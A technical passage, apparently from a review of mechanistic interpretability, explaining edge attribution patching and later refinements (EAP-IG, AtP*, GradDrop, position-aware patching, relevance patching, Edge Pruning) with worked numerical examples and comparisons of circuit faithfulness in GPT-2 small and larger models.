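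Nanda computed the gradient on the corrupted run and estimated the effect of inserting clean activations, while Syed and colleagues computed it on the clean run and estimated the effect of inserting corrupted ones. The formula works in both directions, but the two estimates can differ because they extrapolate from different points.

On the indirect-object task, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys and values. They were poor for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large one. Part of the error comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each component. It is close to linear when a patch changes a small part of the vector, but not when the patch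 replaces all of it.

Estimates also fail where the model's response is nearly flat. If an attention weight is close to 0, a small change in the head's query barely moves it, so the gradient is tiny, but a full patch might still push the weight close to 1 and change the answer. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms, because a researcher can check a flagged component with an exact test but has no reason to return to one that scored near zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two causes of these misses and proposed remedies.

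### The 2019 head score as a special case

If the replacement value is zero, a′ − a is −a, and the estimated change becomes −a · ∇m(a). For the head above, that is −(1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.3)) = −0.4. With the loss as the metric, the absolute value of this estimate, averaged over a dataset, is HISP, the score that Michel, Levy and Neubig normalised by layer and used for pruning.

The estimates of −0.4 and −1.0 differ because of the second coordinate. It is already 0 on the clean prompt, so zero ablation leaves it unchanged, but it is 2 on the corrupted prompt, and patching in that value accounts for the additional −0.6. Zero ablation estimates the effect of removing the head's contribution on the clean prompt, while patching in the corrupted activation also includes the effect of adding its contribution on the corrupted prompt.

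In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues note that their version of HISP, which uses corrupted activations instead of zeros, is equivalent to attribution patching apart from the absolute value. Their comparison of HISP with ACDC had therefore already tested a form of attribution patching on nodes, under the older name and with scores normalised by layer.

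Nanda's post also includes a version that estimates the effect of setting each attention weight to zero, by multiplying the weight by its gradient. It needs no corrupted prompt, so it works on any text where a head does something interesting. But like HISP, it also picks up heads that only signal that a name comes next.

### One gradient for all incoming edges

Patching an edge from node u to node v changes only u's term in v's input. Because v's input is a sum, adding a small amount to any one term adds the same amount to the total. The gradient of the metric is therefore the same for every incoming term, and equals the gradient at v's input, g_v. The estimate for the edge is

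score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · g_v

where u and u′ now stand for the node's clean and corrupted outputs.

Suppose heads A and D both send their outputs only to two later heads, B and C. A is the head from the earlier example, and D outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (2, 0) on the corrupted one.

| Edge | Change in output | Gradient at receiving input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | (−1, 2) | (0.4, −0.3) | −1.0 |
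| A → C | (−1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| D → B | (0, −1) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.3 |
| D → C | (0, −1) | (0.1, 0.2) | −0.2 |

The two differences and two gradients give four edge scores. By the chain rule, a node's attribution score is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores, which is −0.7 for A and 0.1 for D. D's node score is small because its two edges have opposite effects, so only the edge scores show that D affects both later heads.

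GPT-2 small has 157 possible sources (the token vector, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 445 inputs that receive them (three per head, one per MLP block and one for the final output). So 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Each edge still needs its own score, but that score is only a dot product, and Nanda points out that a matrix multiplication can compute many of them together.

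An edge score needs the gradient through a single component that reads the residual stream, but ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the stream as a whole, which combines the effects through every component that reads it. Nanda suggests imagining that each component reads its own copy of the stream, so that the gradient at each copy contains only that component's share.

### Top-k selection

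Syed and colleagues turned these estimates into a search algorithm. It scores every edge, averaging over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. As with HISP, the user chooses k. The same ranking gives circuits of every size, whereas ACDC needs a new run for each threshold.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Syed and colleagues contrast EAP's constant number of passes with ACDC's, which they incorrectly describe as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its passes grow roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of 100 nodes has at most 4,950 edges and a graph of 200 has at most 19,900, about four times as many. Under exponential growth, each added node would multiply the number of passes by a constant factor. The 2024 version omits the claim. EAP still needs far fewer passes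 than ACDC on GPT-2 small, three compared with up to 32,491.

### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence as the metric for ACDC, but EAP can't use it. On the clean run, before any patch, the output is the full model's own, so the divergence is 0. This is the lowest value it can take, so the gradient there is also zero. EAP multiplies each change in activation by that gradient, so every edge scores 0.

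For example, suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A patch that lowers the logit difference by 1 reduces the probability of "Mary" to 0.77 and gives a divergence of 0.059. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1 increases the probability to 0.96 and gives a divergence of 0.035. Both patches change the output, but the divergence has zero slope at the unpatched output, where EAP takes its gradient. ACDC avoids this problem because it makes each swap and then measures the divergence. A gradient from the corrupted run, as in Nanda's version, would generally avoid it because the output there already differs from the clean one.

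Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, such as logit difference. This limits EAP to tasks where someone can specify right and wrong answers, while KL divergence works for any next-token prediction. EAP-IG, introduced in 2024, removes the restriction by taking gradients at other points.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, using the circuits found by hand as ground truth. They compared its ROC curves with those of ACDC, run once with the task's metric and once with KL divergence. EAP had the largest area under the curve on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the docstring task.

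From this they concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but their curves do not include HISP or subnetwork probing. For those, they relied on Conmy and colleagues' finding that ACDC had beaten both, a result that depended on the metric and the replacement values. They also used the same doubtful answer keys.

EAP's advantage over ACDC is surprising because EAP only approximates the kind of test that ACDC performs exactly. One reason may be that ACDC discards the negative heads on the indirect-object task when its metric is logit difference. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their estimated effect, so a harmful edge ranks as high as an equally strong helpful one. Corrupting an edge from a negative name mover raised the logit difference by an estimated 0.31 on average, while corrupting an edge from a name mover lowered it by an estimated 0.09. The circuit Syed and colleagues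 show for this task contains both negative heads.

The way the answer keys were built probably helped EAP as well. The indirect-object key contains many parallel routes, and ACDC tends to keep only one of them. EAP scores each edge with the whole model in place, so it can give several parallel edges high scores.

### Weak agreement with exact patching

EAP did not win because its estimates were accurate. Patching every edge exactly was too expensive in GPT-2 small, so Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on the docstring task, which uses a four-layer model. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, meaning that the estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the measured effects. The line of best fit was

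measured effect = 0.531 × estimate − 0.049

They took the slope to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but a weak correlation lowers the slope by itself. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the measured effects' spread to the estimates' spread. The correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02, which means the two were almost equally spread out. If EAP had simply doubled every effect, the correlation would have been perfect and the estimates would have had twice the spread. The errors are mostly scatter, so halving every score would not correct them.

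To find the source of the largest errors, Syed and colleagues gradually moved an edge's value from clean to corrupted and recorded the metric along the way. For the edge with the highest estimate, which enters the key of head 1.4, corruption raised the logit difference slightly. The curve rose steeply at first and then bent downwards, so extending its initial slope greatly overestimated the rise.

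The outliers Syed and colleagues examined all involved edges that start at the embeddings, the vectors for tokens and their positions. A vector halfway between two words' vectors belongs to no word, and they suspect that such unusual inputs cause the bend. Nanda had also expected poor estimates at the embeddings, because the inputs there are discrete.

### Why a poor estimate can still select a good circuit

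Selecting the top k edges uses only their order, so an error in an estimate changes the circuit only if it moves an edge across the cut-off. For example, if four edges have measured effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.02, and estimated effects of 2.4, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.01, every choice of k gives the same circuit as the measured effects would, even though some of the estimates are wrong by a factor of two or three.

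Few edges are likely to cross the threshold if most scores are close to zero and the important ones are far from zero. On the indirect-object task, scores had a standard deviation of 0.1403 for edges in the answer key and 0.0083 for the rest, a ratio of about 17. Only six edges outside the key scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The ratio of standard deviations was about 12 on Greater-Than but only about 4 on docstrings, which may help explain why EAP did worse than ACDC on that task.

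Hanna and colleagues provide further evidence that the order of the top edges matters most. They compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Over all edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with that of exact patching, and EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently more accurate. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only among roughly the top 50 edges, yet it often found more faithful circuits and never clearly worse ones. Missing one essential edge can ruin a circuit, whereas an error among thousands of irrelevant edges has little effect.

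Exact effects are also an imperfect target. On the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits chosen by exact single-edge effects soon reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those chosen by EAP's approximation levelled off at about 0.6. But on a task of naming the category a word belongs to, exact effects gave less faithful circuits than EAP-IG with KL divergence.

An edge's effect in the full model, where other edges may carry the same information, can differ from its effect in a circuit where most of them are gone. Bhaskar and colleagues criticize EAP for this reason, because its scores ignore which other edges are present. More accurate estimates don't solve this problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which uses some exact tests to improve the rest of the estimates, acknowledges that low error on individual effects does not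 imply a faithful circuit.

An inaccurate estimate can be useful when a model has backup heads. When a patch disables a name mover in GPT-2 small, the backup heads compensate by adjusting their attention, so the exact effect is small. Nanda observed that these adjustments cancel the damage over the full step from one activation to the other, but not at every point along the way. The initial slope can therefore be large and show that the name mover matters, even if it gives the wrong size or direction for the final effect. A similar reason may partly explain why HISP ranked heads better than measured removals did.

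### Running ACDC on EAP's output

ACDC takes other edges into account because it tests each edge in the circuit left by earlier removals. Syed and colleagues therefore used EAP to discard the least important edges, then ACDC to search the rest. On the docstring task, the combination matched the answer key better than EAP alone, and they recommended running EAP first in future work.

The evidence comes from one task on a small model, but the saving would be larger on a bigger model. If EAP reduced GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, ACDC would need at most 1,000 tests instead of 32,491. Running EAP first has a risk, though, because ACDC only removes edges and can't recover one that EAP wrongly discarded.

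### Who introduced the edge version

There is support for crediting either Nanda or Syed and colleagues with introducing edge attribution patching (EAP). Hanna and colleagues credit Nanda, while Bhaskar and colleagues credit Syed and colleagues, as does *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability.

Nanda's post already contains the edge formula, under the name "direct attribution path patching". Nanda used it on pairs of heads in the indirect-object task and recovered some of the known connections. For instance, S-inhibition head 8.6 received information through its value from two induction heads and a duplicate-token head, and it affected the name movers through their queries. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation uses essentially the same arguments. Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did the work in February and March 2022, before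 the post was written. Kramár and colleagues, who include Nanda, date attribution patching to 2022, probably for this reason.

Nanda's post did not turn the scores into a complete circuit or compare them systematically with known ones, though he hoped that ACDC might use attribution patching. Syed and colleagues' version began as a hackathon project, *arena hackathon attribution patching*, by lucyfarnik, Aaquib111 and canrager, which combined existing circuit-discovery algorithms with Nanda's approximation. Conmy supervised the project and later suggested scoring edges instead of nodes, which Syed found outperformed ACDC. Syed, Rager and Conmy presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. They took the estimate for a single edge from Nanda and added the ranking of all edges, the top-k selection and the tests against known circuits.

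## Integrated gradients and other corrections to edge attribution

Edge attribution patching (EAP) extrapolates from a single gradient, taken on the clean input. Its score can be close to zero for an edge that matters, either because the model's response is flat at that point or because effects of opposite sign cancel. From 2024 onwards, researchers corrected these errors one at a time, with methods that usually require a few more passes through the model.

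### Flat responses

Suppose the metric is M(a) = min(a, 1), where a is an activation. The metric rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at 3 is 0, so the gradient-based estimate of this change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the component looks irrelevant.

When one key changes and everything else stays fixed, the attention weight on that key follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves the input of that curve from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. Extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found many misses among queries and keys in the language model Pythia-12B, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot.

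Their method, AtP*, computes this one step exactly. It calculates the new attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. The linear approximation then applies only to the rest of the model. If that gradient is 2, the estimate in the example becomes −1.76 instead of −0.04.

Keys require more computation, because each one affects the attention weights at every later position. For a prompt of T tokens, replacing the keys one at a time would take on the order of T³ operations. But changing one key rescales all the other weights at a position by the same factor, so the work can be reduced to the order of T². Correcting for both queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt that asks for a city's country, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in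 ranking attention components.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Other parts of a model besides attention can also saturate. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, uses a more general remedy called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to find which parts of an input matter. It averages the slope along the straight line from the corrupted value to the clean one. In the example with M(a) = min(a, 1), five steps give the points 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. As the steps get smaller, the estimate approaches the true change of −1, because the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest.

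For an edge from node u to node v, the EAP-IG score is

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/n) × (g_v(z_1) + … + g_v(z_n))

z_k = z′ + (k/n) × (z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, u and u′ are the node's outputs on those prompts, and g_v is the gradient at the input of v. With five steps, the first blend is one-fifth clean, so the model receives a vector that is 20% "John" and 80% "Sally" at the position where the clean prompt has its second "John" and the corrupted one has "Sally". The last blend is the clean prompt itself, so a single step would give ordinary EAP. KL divergence has a usable gradient at the other blends.

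Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, but three or more gave similar results on all three tasks. They chose five to leave a margin. Integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the true integral. They suggest that fewer are enough here because an accurate integral may not matter much for choosing edges, and because the two prompts in a matched pair are closer together than inputs such as a photograph and a black image.

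### Interpolating inputs or activations

In the example, the activation a moved in a straight line from 0 to 3. EAP-IG moves only the embeddings in a straight line, so the output of a head deep in the model may follow a curved path between its two values. Using more steps therefore doesn't guarantee the exact effect of a patch.

Marks and colleagues, in their work on sparse feature circuits, instead moved each node's own activation along the straight line. With enough steps, this does converge on the effect of patching that node. But changing a node in an early layer also changes the nodes after it, so the method has to handle each group of parallel components separately. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups (the embeddings, 12 sets of heads and 12 MLP blocks). At five steps per group, the method needs 125 forward and backward passes, while EAP-IG needs 5. On Hanna and colleagues' six tasks, the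 two methods found about equally faithful circuits. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit package avoids the extra passes by moving all activations at once, but its circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG's on every task except indirect-object identification.

A much cruder method, which averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, did almost as well as EAP-IG. It overshoots in the min(a, 1) example, giving −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, but EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. Most of the gain over EAP seems to come from evaluating the gradient somewhere other than the clean input, and little from integrating carefully.

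### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues also changed how they built a circuit from the scores. The highest-scoring edges can include some that lead to a node with no selected outgoing edges. Their greedy search starts from the model's final output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that enter a node already in the circuit, along with the node the edge comes from. This gives every node a path to the output. Some nodes may still receive no input from the rest of the circuit, and a final step deletes them.

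They were looking for circuits that kept 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of single edges:

| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | John gives the milk to "Mary" | With logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that", then "she" | EAP and EAP-IG trail exact patching up to 500 edges, but still pass 0.8 |
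| Greater-Than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17", then a number above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of", then "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", then "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely until they reach 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other", then "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway there |

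EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and the model needs that edge for this task. EAP's circuits also contained many heads with no incoming edges. The clean-up deleted these heads, which left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty. In the larger models GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two clearly differed, although Hanna and colleagues could test only 100 examples per task.

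### High overlap with low faithfulness

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can contain most of the nodes in a hand-found circuit and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

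Counting shared nodes doesn't show which connections between them were kept, and one missing edge near the input can disable everything after it. The hand-found indirect-object circuit also includes no MLP blocks, so a method's score doesn't improve when it finds the ones that the task needs.

Overlap is also a misleading measure of whether a model handles two tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for capitals and categories had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that of the nodes in at least one of the circuits, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so overlap alone cannot predict this difference. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences,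 had an overlap of 0.64, only slightly higher, yet each worked well on the other's task.

Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation is high partly because circuits that share almost no nodes fail on each other's tasks, as expected. Among pairs with moderate overlap, the amount of overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

This is a problem for the 2023 comparisons of ACDC, EAP and the older methods, which relied heavily on agreement with known circuits. Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG's category circuit may score so well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

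### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later components, and backup heads often give these two effects opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so patching changes the metric by 0.10. If a linear estimate overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

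AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through the eighth. Blocking the eighth layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01 as before. GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 to account for the component's own layer, so the score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This is ten times the earlier estimate, though its exact match with the true effect is a coincidence.

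In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with an indirect effect cancelling most of the direct one. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect paths.

GradDrop adds as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found it less useful when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts. They also recommend leaving it out when scoring edges, since the cancelling routes leave a component by different edges and each edge has its own score. They would keep the attention correction for edges, but on a 20-token prompt it makes scoring each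 edge into a query or key take about ten times as much computation. They based these recommendations for edges on operation counts and didn't test them.

### A limit on what the estimates miss

Patching millions of low-scoring components one by one is impractical, so Kramár and colleagues estimate an upper limit on how large an effect any of them could have. They patch random sets of components, with each component having a 1% or 3% chance of being included. If sets that include a certain neuron change the metric by 0.35 on average and sets without it by 0.30, the neuron's own effect is about 0.05. A statistical test on these averages then gives an upper limit, for instance at 99% confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024, and more samples make the limit tighter.

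The calculation assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive. When components interact, the estimate for each one has an error proportional to its total interaction with the others, which is one reason to keep the sets small. Models with backup heads clearly violate this assumption to some extent.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in blocks, and AtP* found some important components sooner. They recommend the full AtP* method for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.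 They evaluated only the ranking of components, so the results don't show whether the estimated effects were the right size. They also did not check the components against known circuits.

### Scoring each token position separately

EAP adds an edge's scores over the positions in a prompt, which allows another kind of cancellation. An edge that scores 0.9 at the second "John" and −0.9 at the final word has a total of 0. Adding scores can also rank the wrong edges higher, since an edge that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions outranks one that scores 0.9 at the single position where it matters.

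In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts with the same method changed only 3.9%. For the edges that many small scores had pushed up, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

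Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every component a separate copy at each position. Edges within a position get ordinary EAP scores. But attention moves information between positions, so PEAP also needs edges between them. To score one, it swaps a single key, value or query for its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. As in AtP*, the attention weights are exact and only the later computation is approximate. The graph becomes much larger. Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on typical indirect-object prompts and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

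Averaging edge scores by position requires each position to mean the same thing in every prompt, but real prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. For example, the subject span might be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague", which takes up more tokens, in another prompt. PEAP scores the edges between individual tokens, adds up those that connect the same two spans, and averages the totals over prompts. It then runs a greedy search, like EAP-IG's, on a graph with one position per span. To test the circuit on a given prompt, it converts each span back into that prompt's tokens.

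A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft one from each of three groups of five prompts, merge the drafts, and then divide up every prompt using the merged schema. It produced better schemas when the researchers also marked the tokens to which the studied model was most sensitive. Between 48% and 100% of prompts were correctly formatted in a single run, so they ran the process three times and kept the best result.

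They judged circuits by how often the circuit's top prediction matched the model's. On all three of their tasks, circuits with positions matched the model at much smaller sizes than circuits without them, and on Greater-Than they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Schemas that Claude generated with the sensitivity marks worked about as well as schemas written by people.

One of the tasks used sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", in which Llama-3-8B wrongly resolves "she" to the nurse. Small circuits often gave the right answer, while larger ones reproduced the model's mistake. A circuit that corrects the model is not a faithful explanation of it, and a researcher who stopped at a small circuit would have missed whatever causes the bias.

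Schemas also have limits. Adding up the scores within a span can make scores from different tokens cancel out. Because the spans have a fixed order, sentences that mention Mary first need a separate circuit from those that mention John first, unless one span covers both names.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies PEAP to language models that rate text, a task that requires comparing passages in different parts of the prompt. There is no single right answer whose logit could serve as the metric, so the study uses the expected rating. If a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the expected rating is 4.1. The change between prompts should raise the rating in some pairs and lower it in others, so an edge that carries the relevant information would have positive scores on some pairs and negative scores on others.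 The study corrects for these differences in sign before adding up the scores.

### Replacing gradients with propagation rules

In deep models, gradients can be too noisy for even a rough ranking. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Voita and colleagues had used to rank attention heads in 2019. Relevance patching keeps the rest of the formula, including the difference between corrupted and clean activations, and needs no extra passes through the model.

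Most of the rules treat part of a non-linear operation as a constant. Many models use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, GELU is near the bottom of a dip, so its gradient is only 0.001. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, which gives a coefficient of 0.227. If a patch moves x from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01. The gradient-based estimate of this change is almost zero, while RelP's is 1.75 × 0.227 = 0.40. This is still too low, but the component no longer looks irrelevant. Similar rules hold the layer normalisation scale and the attention weights constant.

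Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

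The rule for attention may be part of the reason. If attention weights are treated as constants, no credit can flow back through queries and keys, so a head that works by changing where another head attends gets no credit for that effect. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work this way. AtP* instead computes the change in attention weights exactly.

These correlations are for whole components on one task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of circuits whose nodes were learned features, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took much less computation. However, RelP needs suitable rules chosen for each model architecture, whereas a gradient works on any of them.

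### How much the circuits vary

All these methods produce a score from a sample of prompts, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies. It reports the average overlap between pairs of circuits for the same task and model, as the share of their combined members that both contain:

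| Task | Model | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Two circuits with 100 members each would share about 78 of them at an overlap of 0.64 and about 94 at 0.89. In the two Llama comparisons, the model further trained as an assistant had a higher overlap on Greater-Than but a lower one on the indirect-object task, so neither model is consistently more stable.

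The error varied much less than the circuits' membership did. For Llama-3.2-1B on Greater-Than, where the circuits differed most, the standard deviation of the error was 4% of its average. In GPT-2 small it was 40%, but only because the average was close to zero. With ACDC, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the error varied much less than the membership. A stable error is therefore not evidence that the circuit is stable.

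Part of the variation comes from the approximation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also compares EAP with exact ablation of each edge. EAP's scores were generally smaller and varied less in absolute terms, but they varied more relative to their size. Before claiming that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism, a researcher should at least repeat the search on new samples of prompts, report how much the circuits overlap, and test that edge with exact patching.

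## Learned masks over edges

EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, and ACDC decides whether to keep each edge before it tests the next. A learned mask avoids both limitations because training adjusts all the edges together. Subnetwork probing had learned masks over weights and neurons, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to heads and MLP blocks. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which learns masks over the edges themselves.

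### One mask per edge

Edge Pruning freezes the model and gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. If a node has incoming edges from heads A and D, its input is

z_A × a + (1 − z_A) × a′ + z_D × d + (1 − z_D) × d′

Here a and d are the outputs of heads A and D in the current run, and a′ and d′ are their stored outputs on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a = (1, 0), a′ = (0, 2), d = (2, 1) and d′ = (2, 0).

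| z_A | z_D | Input to the node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (3, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) + (2, 0) = (3, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 2) + (2, 1) = (2, 3) |
| 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 1) + (2, 1) = (2.5, 2) |

A mask of 1 keeps the edge's original value, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted value. A mask of 0.5 sends an equal blend of the two. Blending lets gradient descent move the mask gradually, although a finished circuit can't contain blended values.

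The slope of the loss with respect to z_A is (a − a′) · g, where g is the gradient at the node's input. This is the edge's EAP score with the sign reversed. EAP computes it once, with every edge clean, whereas Edge Pruning recomputes it at every training step as the other masks change. Recomputing it also lets Edge Pruning use KL divergence, which has a usable slope once some edges are partly corrupted.

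During training, Bhaskar and colleagues sample the masks from hard concrete distributions. They minimise the KL divergence plus a penalty for missing a target sparsity, the share of edges removed. The target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so it can exceed 100%. With edge masks alone, they had trouble removing enough edges. A second mask on each node multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges, so training can remove all of an unimportant node's outgoing edges together.

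The method needs a lot of memory. An ordinary transformer adds each output to the residual stream and keeps only the total, but here every node reads a different mix of the earlier outputs, so the program has to store each one separately. In GPT-2 small, the final output reads from 157 sources, so the program must store 157 vectors per position instead of one, plus their corrupted counterparts.

After training, each mask must be rounded to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average mask value as the share of edges to keep, then search for the threshold that keeps that share. If the average is 0.03, they keep the 3% of edges with the highest values. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can change what the circuit does, since an edge with a mask of 0.4 contributed during training but may contribute nothing afterwards.

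### Results on GPT-2 small and compiled programs

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on held-out prompts. The methods were similarly faithful on gendered pronouns and on a single-template version of the indirect-object task until the circuits became very sparse. Edge Pruning was much more faithful on Greater-Than and on a 30-template version of the indirect-object task. On the 30-template version, its circuit with 98.8% of edges removed matched an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed, which had over 2.65 times as many edges.

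They also varied the number of training prompts for the 30-template task, with about 96.6% of edges removed each time:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

ACDC's circuit did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning improved with more data, and the extra data required little more computation because the number of training steps stayed fixed. At 32 prompts per step, 3,000 steps cover 96,000 prompts, almost the whole set.

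EAP's longer time on the large set is less informative. Both methods run the clean and corrupted prompts and one backward pass, so the fourfold difference per prompt probably comes from the implementation. EAP also gained nothing from the extra prompts, so a user could stop at 200.

The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which had appeared three months earlier. It also leaves out subnetwork probing, on the grounds that ACDC had beaten it by a wide margin. In the 2023 tests, however, ACDC's lead on the indirect-object task was small even in the setting that suited it best.

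On the two compiled programs from the ACDC tests, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly using zeros as replacement values, as ACDC had. On the list reversal program, training tended to remove too many edges or too few until Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of steps to 6,000.

### A 13-billion-parameter model

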